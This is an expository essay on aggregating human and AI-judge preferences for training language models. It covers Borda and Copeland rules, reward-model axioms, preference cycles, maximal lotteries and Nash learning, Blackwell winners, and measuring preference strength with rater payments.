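Language models often produce the same answer in slightly different words, so the number of versions of an answer in a sample can depend more on the model than on raters' opinions. Exact copies are easy to merge, but deciding which paraphrases should count as one answer is harder. Procaccia and colleagues call a fitting method robust if adding an output very similar to an existing one barely changes any of the scores. They prove that the standard fit isn't robust, even with a penalty on large scores.

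Procaccia and colleagues weight each output by the share of the space of possible outputs that lies closer to it than to any other output in the data. They multiply the loss for each pair by both outputs' weights. Near-duplicates share a region of the space, so adding another one barely changes their combined weight. They prove that this weighted fit is robust to near-duplicates, provided that similar outputs have similar win probabilities. They also compared the standard and weighted reward models on answers to a single prompt, with language models as the raters, and near-duplicates changed the standard model much more.

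With the weights, B comes first in the five-rater example if C and its copies occupy more than a fifth of the space, however many copies there are. The result still depends on C's share of the space, and an answer unlike any other could have a large share. The developer also has to choose a measure of distance, and two solutions to a mathematics problem might differ in a single digit when only one of them is right.

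Majority labels avoid the problem in this example because A beats every copy of C, but they don't avoid it when there is a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each has one win. If a copy of C is added, B gets a second win and comes first.

### When a reward model overrules everyone

A fit with free scores never contradicts a unanimous preference among raters with consistent rankings. If every rater ranks A above B, then anyone who ranks B above C also ranks A above C. A therefore does at least as well as B against every other output and beats B head to head, so its Borda score is higher.

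Reward models can lose this guarantee because they compute scores from features that the outputs share. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, a linear reward, where each output's score is a weighted sum of its numerical features and the weights are the same for every output. This corresponds to training only the last layer of a reward model on top of a fixed language model. The paper proves that the linear reward that minimizes the logistic loss, or any of many other convex losses, can rank output A below output B even when every rater prefers A. This can happen even if each rater's own ranking comes from a linear reward on the same features.

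Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the cause with an example that needs only one rater. Suppose three outputs have two features each, and the rater gives the first feature a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1:

| Output | Features | Rater's value | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
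| C | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The fitted scores use the weights that minimise the logistic loss, among weights whose squares add up to 1. These weights are about 1.00 and 0.06, and they put B above C, although the only rater prefers C to B. Their total loss is 1.34, compared with 1.68 for the rater's own weights scaled to the same size.

A differs greatly from B and C in the first feature, so a large weight on that feature reduces the loss on the two comparisons that involve A. B and C are so similar that the loss on their comparison stays close to 0.69 whichever scores higher. Ranking B and C correctly would require moving weight to the second feature, which would increase the loss on the other two comparisons by more than it reduced the loss on this one.

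Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on the weights to a budget. Without a limit, the developer could scale up the weights of a single consistent rater until the loss was almost zero, and every pair would be in the right order. Disagreement among raters limits the weights even if the developer doesn't, because large weights give confident predictions, which produce a large loss on every pair where some raters hold the opposite view.

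Ge and colleagues use this in their proof. Two groups of raters agree on only one pair, whose two outputs are nearly identical. The disputed pairs almost completely determine the weights, and the resulting score ranks the agreed pair in the opposite order from the one both groups prefer.

Majority labels don't solve this problem. Ge and colleagues prove that any method that uses only majority labels and returns a linear reward will sometimes contradict a unanimous preference, because it can't distinguish a 5–0 vote from a 3–2 vote. Their alternative fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the outputs that some linear reward can put there while respecting all the unanimous preferences and the places already filled, and picks the one with the highest Copeland score.

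A more flexible reward model doesn't remove the problem in principle. Hollender and Kraiczy extend the result to polynomials of any fixed degree and to small neural networks with one hidden layer and a limit on the size of their parameters. Their construction for polynomials of degree d needs d(d + 1) + 2 outputs, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. They conjecture that it also applies to transformers, the networks behind language models. These results show that a failure is possible but not how often one occurs.

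*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) measured the frequency on real preferences from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that writes statements to help groups find common ground. For each question, five people ranked four statements. The researchers described each statement by 768 features and fitted linear rewards to 500 questions at a time.

| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed |
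|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss | 2.2% | 22.7% |
| Their method | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Nasipuri and colleagues require the scores to agree with all unanimous preferences and as many majority preferences as cycles allow. To make this possible, they let each output's score differ from the linear reward, while keeping these differences and the linear reward's errors small. They then discard the differences and use only the linear reward.

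Where the logistic loss reverses unanimous pairs, the cause must be the linear restriction or incomplete fitting, because free scores would reverse none of them. The reversed majority pairs are harder to interpret, since free scores would contradict some majorities too. All the figures come from the pairs used for fitting, so they don't show which method would do better on new statements.

Better data may also help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward respects every unanimous preference if the differences between compared outputs are spread evenly across all directions and have the same length. Developers can easily rescale the differences to the same length, but evening out the directions may require new comparisons. Even with such data, the fitted reward can contradict a consistent majority ranking.

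### Is the Borda winner a good choice?

Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to, which suits a system that gives one answer to people with different tastes. Some output always has the highest Borda score, though several may tie, whereas there may be no Condorcet winner. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, with free scores, an extra win for A over B never lowers A's fitted score relative to any other output.

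The main objection is that the fit can reject an output that a large majority ranks first. Suppose a share q of the raters ranks A first and B second, and the rest rank B first and A last. With n outputs, B has the higher Borda score whenever q is less than (n − 1)/n. With eight outputs, the fit would return B even if 87 of 100 raters ranked A first.

That might be right if the other 13 find A offensive, since B is everyone's first or second choice, but it would be wrong if A is the correct answer and the 13 misread it. The rankings are the same in both cases, and they don't show how strongly anyone objects. Halpern and colleagues also mention a standard criticism that Borda's rule favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

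The case for the Condorcet winner is stronger when there is only one judge and some comparisons are harder than others. Suppose A is slightly better than seven other answers but takes a different approach, so the judge prefers it to each of them only about 60 percent of the time. The other seven are similar to one another, and B, the best of them, beats the other six 90 percent of the time. B's Borda score is 0.83 and A's is about 0.6, so the fit returns B. There are no conflicting tastes here, and B wins only because its comparisons are easier. Majority labels would correctly put A first.

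Critics also object that adding or removing a losing output can change the Borda winner. By Arrow's theorem, no ranking method that respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator can avoid such effects entirely. Rankings by Copeland score are affected too, as the copy of C in the cycle shows. But if there is a Condorcet winner, adding outputs that lose to it can't change the Copeland winner. Two copies of C among eight answers can be enough to change the Borda winner even then.

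## How can an output be chosen when every output loses to another?

Suppose A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with probability 0.6, and C beats A with probability 0.7. Whichever output a system returns, the judge would usually prefer one of the others. We assume these probabilities are exact, so more comparisons won't break the cycle. The three probabilities add up to 2.2, but raters with consistent rankings can't produce a total above 2, so some judgements must come from an inconsistent judge.

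A developer can apply a fixed rule that overrides some verdicts, or draw an output at random with probabilities that depend on the verdicts.

### The top cycle and the Copeland winner

The top cycle is the smallest set of outputs whose members all beat every output outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, the top cycle contains only that output. Otherwise, assuming no ties, it contains at least three outputs. In the example, it contains all three. Restricting the choice to the top cycle rules out outputs that lose to all of its members, but doesn't determine which member to return.

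A knockout without ties always selects a member of the top cycle. A chain of wins leads from the champion to every other output, and no chain that starts outside the top cycle can reach a member, because outsiders lose to every member. Keeping a running champion gives the same guarantee.

The guarantee is weak. Suppose three raters rank four outputs ABCD, BCDA and CDAB. A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, so all four are in the top cycle. Suppose also that the outputs arrive in the order C, B, A, D and each new one is compared with the current winner. B beats C, A beats B and D beats A, so the system returns D, even though all three raters prefer C to D.

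Choosing the output with the most wins, or the highest Copeland score, avoids this mistake. As with Borda scores, if raters with consistent rankings all prefer C to D, C gets the higher Copeland score. The output with the highest Copeland score also always belongs to the top cycle. But ties are common. Here B and C have two wins each, and in the cycle of three, every output has one win.

Choosing an output still requires breaking the tie. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a reward model breaks it according to the noise in its training data. Further training can then amplify even a tiny difference in scores.

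### Reversing the weakest verdicts

We can also turn a cycle into a ranking by reversing verdicts until no cycle remains. In the example, B's win over C is the narrowest. Reversing it gives the order C, A, B, so the system returns C. C still loses to B 60 percent of the time, but A loses to C 70 percent of the time and B loses to A 90 percent.

C, A, B is also the maximum-likelihood order. If we judge each pair once, the verdicts match it with probability 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.252. The next best order is A, B, C, with probability 0.162. The higher likelihood of C, A, B is a good reason to choose C if a true ranking exists and the judgements are noisy evidence about it. That reason doesn't apply if the cycle is a real feature of the judge's preferences, because then there is no true ranking.

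With more outputs, a developer must decide whether to reverse as few verdicts as possible or to take their strength into account. Computer scientists call the first problem the minimum feedback arc set, and the second is a weighted form of Kemeny's voting rule. *Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) gives a four-output example in which the two methods pick different winners. When its numbers are scaled down to realistic win probabilities, C beats A 92 percent of the time, but B and D beat C only 62 and 65 percent of the time. Reversing the fewest verdicts means reversing C's win over A, which puts A first. Maximum likelihood, which accounts for strength, keeps that win and reverses C's two defeats, which puts C first even though it beats only one of the other three.

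Both problems are NP-hard in general. *Close and Sort* solves the maximum-likelihood version quickly for one class of preferences, which can include cycles. It works with the log-odds of each win, log(p/(1 − p)):

1. Represent each output i by an arrow (xᵢ, yᵢ) in the plane, so that the log-odds of i beating j equal xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ.
2. Add a closing arrow that makes all the arrows sum to zero.
3. Sort the arrows counterclockwise by direction.
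4. Start just after the closing arrow and read off the ranking.

The arrows form a closed polygon when laid end to end. The polygon's area increases with the likelihood of the ranking, and sorting the arrows by direction gives the largest area. In the example, we can draw A at 90 degrees, B at 180 and C at 348, which puts the closing arrow at 329. Reading on from the closing arrow gives C, A, B, the same order as before.

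Any three outputs fit this representation exactly, but four or more may not, and the method then uses the closest approximation. Liu, Chen and Yan tested it on 3,600 sets of verdicts, each covering seven language models of similar quality, one AI judge and five questions. In the sets that contained cycles, the gap between the ranking's likelihood and the best possible likelihood was 44 percent smaller with this method than with Borda. The judges had scored each answer separately, so the verdicts on any one question were transitive and the cycles came from combining questions. The comparison also covers the whole ranking, not just its first place.

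Speed hardly matters when choosing among a handful of answers. An exact method that works for any set of verdicts took 0.44 seconds for 18 items and would take less for eight or sixteen. Deciding whether to override the judge at all is the harder problem.

### Drawing an output at random

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over outputs. An output drawn from it wins at least half the time against any single output or a draw from any other distribution.

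We can find such a lottery by treating the choice as a game. Two players each secretly name an output. The first player's payoff is the margin of her output over the other, which is its win probability minus one half. The second player loses the same amount, so the game is zero-sum. A player who always names A will lose to an opponent who names C, so players benefit from being unpredictable. If both players draw from a maximal lottery, they are in a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

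John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that a maximal lottery always exists for a finite set of outputs. In every finite zero-sum game there is a value v such that the first player can average at least v whatever her opponent does, and the opponent can prevent her from averaging more. Here both players have the same options, and swapping their roles reverses the payoffs, so v equals −v and must be zero. Any strategy that guarantees an average of at least zero is a maximal lottery.

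For a cycle of three, each output's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins are 0.4 for A over B, 0.1 for B over C and 0.2 for C over A. The lottery therefore returns A with probability 1/7, B with probability 2/7 and C with probability 4/7. To check the equilibrium, we calculate each output's average margin against the lottery:

- A: (2/7 × 0.4) − (4/7 × 0.2) = 0
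- B: (4/7 × 0.1) − (1/7 × 0.4) = 0
- C: (1/7 × 0.2) − (2/7 × 0.1) = 0

No output gains anything against the lottery, so no mixture of them can either.

The Borda scores are 0.60 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.55 for C. A comes first because it beats B by a wide margin. In the game, that win makes A a strong choice for an opponent, so the lottery has to return C often, because only C beats A.

| Method | Result | Win probability against the toughest rival |
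|---|---|---|
| Copeland score | Three-way tie | – |
| Borda score | A | 0.3 |
| Reversing the weakest verdict | C | 0.4 |
| Maximal lottery | A 1/7, B 2/7, C 4/7 | 0.5 |

If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always returns it. Liu and colleagues prove that if there is no Condorcet winner and there are no ties, the lottery chooses randomly among at least three outputs. Two can't be enough, because one would beat the other and a player would do better by always naming the one that wins.

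### From voting theory to machine learning

Germain Kreweras proposed maximal lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed their theory in 1984. Others have since rediscovered them. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* calls the same distribution the von Neumann winner and uses it to learn from noisy comparisons when there may be no Condorcet winner.

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 experiments with video clips, reached the same solution by thinking about training. Suppose a developer repeatedly samples two outputs from a system, has a judge compare them, and adjusts the system so that the first output does better against the second. If the comparisons reflect a score, this process raises the score. If they contain cycles, the system is in effect playing a zero-sum game against itself, and if it settles, it does so at the minimax equilibrium. One system can play both sides, so the developer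 doesn't need to train two.

Christiano argued that this equilibrium is the only solution that could be sensible when preferences come as comparisons, but that this doesn't prove it is sensible. He defended it by pointing out that no alternative reliably outperforms an output in the equilibrium, because there is always some third output against which the alternative does worse than the equilibrium output. For example, B beats C, but C does better than B against A. This is a weak requirement, since even B meets it in our cycle, despite losing to A nine times out of ten.

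"Only" is also too strong, since reversing the weakest verdict gives an answer. In 2016, Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig gave a firmer argument by proving that maximal lotteries are the only rule with three properties. The rule always picks a Condorcet winner when there is one, it ignores exact copies, and if two groups of raters would each accept the same lottery, the combined group must accept it too. Anyone who wants all three properties therefore has to accept randomness. Halpern and colleagues add that, under certain assumptions about raters, maximal lotteries have the best possible worst-case guarantee for average welfare.

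### Nash learning and self-play

A language model can produce far too many outputs to list, so a developer can't calculate a lottery over all of them. But the model is itself a probability distribution over outputs. Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced, trains the model to approximate the lottery:

1. Raters compare pairs of outputs, as in RLHF.
2. The developer trains a preference model that reads a prompt and two outputs and predicts the probability that the first wins. As *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) notes, this can preserve cycles that a single score would erase.
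3. Two language models play a game in which each tries to produce outputs that beat the other's. A penalty discourages both from moving far from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) explains that this stabilises learning and preserves the model's ability to follow instructions.
4. Training moves the models towards an equilibrium. With the penalty there is only one, and both players use the same model in it, as *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) explains.

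For a single prompt with a finite set of possible outputs, the equilibrium without the penalty is a maximal lottery. In an early test on summarising text, a model trained this way beat one trained with RLHF 59.8 percent of the time, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026).

Swamy and colleagues prove that one model can fill the role of both players. Because the game is symmetric, two players that start with the same strategy and learn by the same method get the same feedback in every round and stay identical. In practice, the developer samples several outputs from one model, has a judge compare every pair, and uses each output's share of wins as its reward. The updated model then produces the next batch.

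Each round rewards outputs according to something like a Borda score, but the opponents change as the model changes. If the model starts by producing A, B and C equally often, A has the highest average win probability, so training makes A more common. C then does best because it beats A. Once C is common, B does best, and so on. The model may keep going round the cycle, but its average over all rounds approaches the maximal lottery. A developer who keeps only the last version could get a model that strongly favours one of the three. The penalty in Nash learning helps because, in some methods that use it, the model itself also converges.

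### What self-play experiments show

In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) tested Direct Nash Optimization, which also aims for the equilibrium. In each of three rounds, the model being trained wrote five answers to each prompt. GPT-4o added a sixth and scored all six from 0 to 6. They paired answers that scored at least 5 with answers that scored at least two points lower (or one point lower if a model's answer beat GPT-4o's). They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely without a separate reward model.

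The table gives win rates against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length. Ordinary DPO here means training on a fixed set of older answers.

| Model | Before | Ordinary DPO | After three rounds | Average length, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7% | 37.0% | 45.3% | 2,237 and 3,786 characters |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8% | 7.1% | 18.4% | 1,375 and 7,506 characters |

These gains are large, but they provide almost no evidence about cycles. GPT-4o gave each answer a score, so its preferences among the six answers to a prompt couldn't be cyclic. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that the theory's guarantees don't apply to the practical method. GPT-4o was also the teacher, the opponent and the judge, which probably favoured models trained on its answers and ratings.

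Their tests of separate components suggest other reasons for the improvement. Removing GPT-4o's answers, removing training pairs carried over from earlier rounds, and accepting only pairs in which GPT-4o's answer won each lowered performance by 6 to 10 points. Varying the number of sampled answers between one and seven changed performance by at most 2.1 points. Each configuration ran only once, so the smaller differences could be chance.

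Results from other methods don't clearly show that allowing for cycles raises benchmark scores. Tsai and colleagues cite INPO (2025), a self-play method that uses a real pairwise preference model and reached 42.6 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0 after correction for length. They also cite SimPO (2024), which assumes a score for each output and reached 44.7 percent. The two methods started from different versions of Llama 3 8B, so the comparison is rough.

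*S-SPPO* (2026) finds that self-play preference optimization also becomes unstable when the judge confidently prefers one of two answers that mean the same thing. Calibrating the training for similarity of meaning removed the decline in performance and brought Llama-3-8B to 47.5 percent on the length-corrected benchmark.

### A lottery over sampled answers

A developer can choose among existing answers without training the language model. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) describes a method called Best-of-Nash, which samples N answers to one prompt, uses a preference model to estimate the win probability for every pair, and calculates the maximal lottery over those answers. The calculation finds the probabilities that maximise the lottery's lowest win rate against any of the N answers. This is a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the goal and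 all the constraints are linear.

They tested the method with 64 answers per prompt, which takes 2,016 comparisons. A separate AI judge compared the result with a reference answer from each data set, counting draws as half a win.

| Data set | One sampled answer | Best-of-Nash |
|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer2 (general helpfulness) | 44.1% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 23.9% | 48.8% |

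On the summaries, this roughly matched a version of the model trained with DPO. Choosing among 64 answers was much better than taking the first one, but the results don't show that a lottery chooses better than a fixed rule, since picking the Borda winner from the 64 would probably also beat a single sample.

Hosseini and colleagues also prove a limit on how exploitable the lottery can be when the preference model is imperfect. They measure exploitability by the duality gap, which is the highest win rate any rival can achieve against the lottery minus the lottery's own lowest win rate. The gap is zero for a perfect lottery and can't exceed 1. With enough samples, it is at most 3εC, where ε is the preference model's typical error and C is one divided by the probability of the base model's least likely answer.

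If there are 100 equally likely answers, C is 100, so the bound is uninformative unless the typical error is below a third of a percentage point. An error of 0.1 percentage points would limit the gap to 0.3, but the theorem would then require about 3,000 samples. Open-ended text has far more possible answers, so this guarantee explains little of the good results.

### What a lottery gives up

A lottery wins at least half the time on average, but the user receives one output, and in a cycle some other output beats it. If a critic can see the chosen output and then propose the strongest alternative, our lottery wins only (1/7 × 0.3) + (2/7 × 0.1) + (4/7 × 0.4), or 30 percent of the time, while always returning C would win 40 percent. The lottery is better only if the critic has to commit to an alternative before the draw. That condition holds in a game with secret moves, but not when a user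 asks for one answer.

A lottery also makes the system nondeterministic, so two people who ask the same question may get different answers even if the candidates and verdicts are identical. This makes decisions harder to audit or explain. Fixing the random seed would make a draw repeatable, but the choice would still be arbitrary. Such randomness may be harmless or even welcome for a creative request. But if the question has a right answer and the cycle comes from the judge's mistakes, a lottery will sometimes return a wrong answer when a better judge would have identified the right one.

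Some researchers see the randomness as an advantage because it produces more varied outputs. Liu and colleagues describe it as a way to preserve minority preferences. But minorities benefit only when the majority preferences have no Condorcet winner, and even then the probabilities don't match the sizes of the groups. If 51 percent of raters prefer A to B and there are no other outputs, the lottery always returns A.

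Improving an output can also lower its chance of selection. If A's win probability over B rises from 0.9 to 1, with nothing else changed, A's chance of selection falls from 14.3 to 12.5 percent. B's falls from 28.6 to 25 percent, and C's rises from 57.1 to 62.5 percent. The equilibrium gives C more probability to counter the stronger A. This makes sense in the game, but it would be hard to explain to someone who had just improved A.

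Exact copies don't cause this problem. If we add a copy of C, the two copies share C's probability of 4/7, while A and B keep theirs. But Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can change the lottery, however close they are to the original. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.501, so the lottery always returns A. We then add a lightly edited version of B that beats A with probability 0.501 but loses to B with the same probability. The three outputs now form a cycle with equal margins, so each has a probability of 1/3, and the chance of getting some version of B rises from zero to 2/3.

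Little is at stake here by the judge's standards, because always returning A would still win at least 49.9 percent of the time against anything. In our main example the margins are larger, so a close enough copy of C would mostly share C's probability. But *S-SPPO* found that AI judges can be overconfident about tiny differences, and then an edit that people would hardly notice can have a real effect.

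### Blackwell winners for several criteria

When a cycle comes from combining criteria, a lottery based only on the overall verdicts may discard useful information about the individual criteria. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two ways of driving a car, one comfortable and one fast. Overall, 60 percent of people prefer the comfortable one, so a maximal lottery would always choose it. But a majority prefers an equal mixture of the two to either one alone, because the mixture is acceptable on both comfort and speed.

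The theory behind maximal lotteries rules this out because it assumes that a mixture's win probability is the average of its parts'. If a rater sees only one drawn output, this assumption is true by definition. The objection therefore applies when people judge a system on its behaviour as a whole, such as a long drive or many conversations.

Bhatia and colleagues instead ask for a win probability on each criterion and have the developer define a target set of acceptable results, such as at least 40 percent on both comfort and speed. The Blackwell winner is the distribution whose results stay as close as possible to the target set against the toughest opponent. With only one criterion and a target of at least 50 percent, the Blackwell winner is a maximal lottery. In a user study on autonomous driving, the Blackwell winner did better than the maximal lottery on people's overall preferences.

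The developer has to choose a target because there may be no distribution that wins at least half the time on every criterion against every opponent. Suppose output A always wins on comfort and output B always wins on speed. An equal mixture wins on comfort only 25 percent of the time against an opponent that always picks A, and on speed only 25 percent of the time against one that always picks B. No other mixture does better on its worse criterion. If the opponent reveals its mixture first, however, we can copy it and win 50 percent of the time on both. In an ordinary zero-sum game, a player who randomises well loses nothing by revealing its mixture first. Here, doing so lowers the win rate we can guarantee from 50 to 25 percent, so the minimax theorem fails, and so do the usual proofs for self-play.

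*Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to language models with a method called PROSPER. For each prompt, an AI judge compares outputs on every item of a checklist written for that prompt. PROSPER finds the item on which the current model does worst against an opponent that favours answers that are hard for the model to beat but stays close to a reference model. It then trains the model to do better on that item. Because the opponent must stay close to the reference model, its best strategy has a simple formula, so there is no second model to train. A drawback is that the training can focus on a trivial item as easily as on an important one.

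They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with this method and with several alternatives. One of these, RLCF, combines the checklist into a single weighted score. GPT-5-mini judged the results on two benchmarks of open-ended requests:

| Training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| Weighted score (RLCF) | 42.5 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| One overall comparison, adapting opponent | 44.2 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
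| Separate items, fixed opponent | 47.6 | 51.2 | 33.6 |
| Separate items, adapting opponent (PROSPER) | 49.2 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

Judging the items separately helped on Arena-Hard but made almost no difference on AlpacaEval. The version with a fixed opponent is the most informative about cycles, because an output's win rate against a fixed opponent on one item is an ordinary score and can't be cyclic. It still achieved 5.2 of the 6.8 points gained on Arena-Hard and 14.1 of the 18.3 gained on AlpacaEval before the length correction. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on handling cycles, though the adapting opponent added a few points on both benchmarks.

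## When is the strength of a preference needed as well as its direction?

If one judge prefers A to every other answer to a prompt, a system that has to return one answer should return A, however much better it is than the rest, so there is no need to ask the judge for the strength of the preference.

Strength matters when a choice involves more than one prompt, more than one person, or an uncertain result. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example of the first case, comparing two models on three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B is better written on the other two, an improvement worth 0.2 on each. B wins two of the three prompts, but A is clearly the better model.

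Combining different people's preferences raises the same problem. Suppose 60 percent of people gain 0.1 from getting A instead of B, and 40 percent gain 1 from getting B instead of A. The majority prefers A, but average welfare is higher with B, because the gains averaged over everyone are 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 from A and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 from B. Average welfare would still be higher with B if its supporters gained only 0.16 each. This calculation assumes that we can compare one person's gain with another's, which many economists and philosophers doubt. We don't need the calculation if the system can give different people different answers, because it can then give each person the option they prefer.

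The third case is risk. If a judge ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, we don't know whether she would rather have B for certain or an even chance of A or C. If A is worth 1 and C is worth 0, she should take B when it is worth 0.9 and gamble when it is worth 0.1. Language models sample their answers, so a developer who chooses between two models is usually choosing between gambles.

### An impossibility theorem for models

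Whitfill and Slocum prove that if a training method learns only which of two answers to a prompt is better, it can't always find the best model available. The proof needs two models and two prompts:

1. Model 1 answers the first prompt better, and model 2 answers the second prompt better. They are otherwise identical.
2. Two developers agree about which answers are better, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other cares more about the second. They therefore want different models.
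3. Both developers give the same verdicts on every pair of answers, so the method returns the same model to both.
4. One of them gets the wrong model.

The theorem is about comparisons between answers to the same prompt, which don't show how improvements on different prompts compare. A developer could find this out by asking which of two answers, each to a different prompt, a person would rather fix. The reply would give only a direction, but it would settle the trade-off in the proof. Asking for strengths on a common scale is a convenient way to get information that links prompts, because one number per prompt then covers every possible combination of improvements.

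Training does make such trade-offs. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run, the total loss fell, but the loss on 27 percent of the examples ended higher than it began.

If the developer's preferences among models satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, a model's value is the sum, over all prompts, of the average score of its answers. Adding 10 to every score on one prompt raises every model's total by 10, so the models' ranking stays the same. Doubling the scores on one prompt, however, makes that prompt count twice as much. A reward model's scores can therefore have a different zero point on each prompt without affecting the choice between models, but their units have to match across prompts.

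### Asking raters what they would pay

To measure preference strengths in a common unit, Whitfill and Slocum asked five raters how much they would pay to replace the worse of two answers with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic data set. One question about data structures had been answered with a spreadsheet error message, and replacing it with a proper list was worth 6.34. Replacing an adequate explanation of "nuclear family" with a slightly better one was worth 0.13. The raters said that naming a payment took about 6 to 10 percent longer than picking the better answer.

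To fit scores to payments, Whitfill and Slocum replace the logistic loss with a squared error. If a rater would pay w to get output W instead of output L, the loss is

(s(W) − s(L) − w)².

They also derive a version of DPO that uses this loss. On pairs held out from training, its error in predicting payments was 56 percent lower than that of ordinary DPO, which was trained only on the directions of the preferences. This shows that the payments are not just noise. But the 56 percent figure exaggerates the new version's advantage, because ordinary DPO was not trained to predict payments and its scores need not be in the same units.

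A better test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that raters could say which model they preferred overall. Training on payments favoured the preferred model in 90.3 percent of 401 trials, compared with 83.3 percent for training on directions. The two methods disagreed in 48 trials. In those, training on payments chose correctly 92 percent of the time and training on directions 33 percent. These figures add up to more than 100 percent because either choice counted as correct when the rater was indifferent. Direction was usually enough, but when using strength changed the choice, the new choice was usually better.

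In a simulation where a reward model supplied the true scores, Whitfill and Slocum trained Mistral-7B on either the exact score differences or only their signs. Training on the differences raised the average score 50 percent more than training on the signs, and raised it more in 2,000 steps than training on the signs did in 14,000. This is close to a best case for training on differences, because the differences contained no errors and the same reward model graded the results.

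Finally, they trained the same base model on the real payments:

| Measure | Trained on directions | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance according to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, where the difference is one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, where the difference is one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
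| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The model trained on payments was correct about as often as the other model, but it was more accurate on the pairs that mattered and less accurate on style, which is a desirable trade-off. Both models were close to chance on most of these measures, though, so we can't infer much from the experiment about how much a strong model would gain.

### How far to trust the payments

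The raters didn't pay anything, and people often say they would pay more than they really would. If everyone overstated every payment by half, the choice of model would stay the same, because all the scores would be multiplied by the same number. But if people exaggerated more about some improvements than others, that could lead to the wrong choice. For example, a rater might name a large sum for removing an offensive remark because it seems the respectable thing to say.

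Money is also worth different amounts to different people. A rich rater may offer ten times as much as a poor one for an improvement they value equally. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divide each rater's payments by their standard deviation, which puts all raters on a similar scale. But if one rater offers more because she cares more about the quality of answers, this adjustment removes that difference too. In the 60–40 example, suppose A's supporters care little about any prompt and B's supporters care a lot about every prompt. After the adjustment, the two groups would seem to care equally, and A would win.

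This matters less for Whitfill and Slocum's purpose, which is to learn one developer's trade-offs between prompts. When different people's preferences are added together, the adjustment amounts to deciding that each person's preferences should have the same total weight. That may be a fair rule, but the payments can't show that it is the right one.

A rater's scale can also drift. After several dreadful answers, an ordinary mistake may seem trivial, and the rater may offer less to fix it. A developer could detect this by repeating some pairs later in the session. A developer could also check whether a rater's amounts add up across three answers to the same prompt. If she would pay $1 to move from C to B and $2 to move from B to A, she should pay about $3 to move from C to A. This condition is stricter than transitivity, which only requires her to prefer A to C. A squared-error fit will average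 out any violations, so the developer has to look for them separately.

Whitfill and Slocum argue that the distribution of payments is evidence against the Bradley–Terry model because it is more sharply peaked than a logistic curve. I don't think this follows. The model's logistic noise describes variation in repeated judgements of one pair, while the spread of payments over many pairs depends mainly on which pairs the raters saw.

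### Why pooled win probabilities don't reveal average welfare

Noisy choices carry some information about strength, so we might hope to do without payments. Suppose each person gets a utility u between 0 and 1 from each output and follows a Bradley–Terry model, preferring A to B with probability

1/(1 + e^(−η(u(A) − u(B)))),

where η measures how sharply choices respond to utility gaps. With η = 10, a person picks an output that is better by 0.1 about 73 percent of the time, and one that is better by 1 almost always.

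In the 60–40 example with η = 10, this noise brings the majority verdict into agreement with average welfare. A's supporters hardly care and often pick B by mistake, while B's supporters almost never pick A, so A wins only 44 percent of the pooled judgements. A wins a majority only if η is above about 16.

We can't rely on this, though. Suppose 31.6 percent of people get a utility of 1 from output B and 0 from every other output, while the remaining 68.4 percent get 0 from B and 0.1 from every other output. With η = 10, every pair of outputs splits 50–50. The average utility of B is 0.316 and that of every other output is 0.068, but the pooled judgements look the same as if nobody had any preference. They would also look the same if A or C took B's place in this example.

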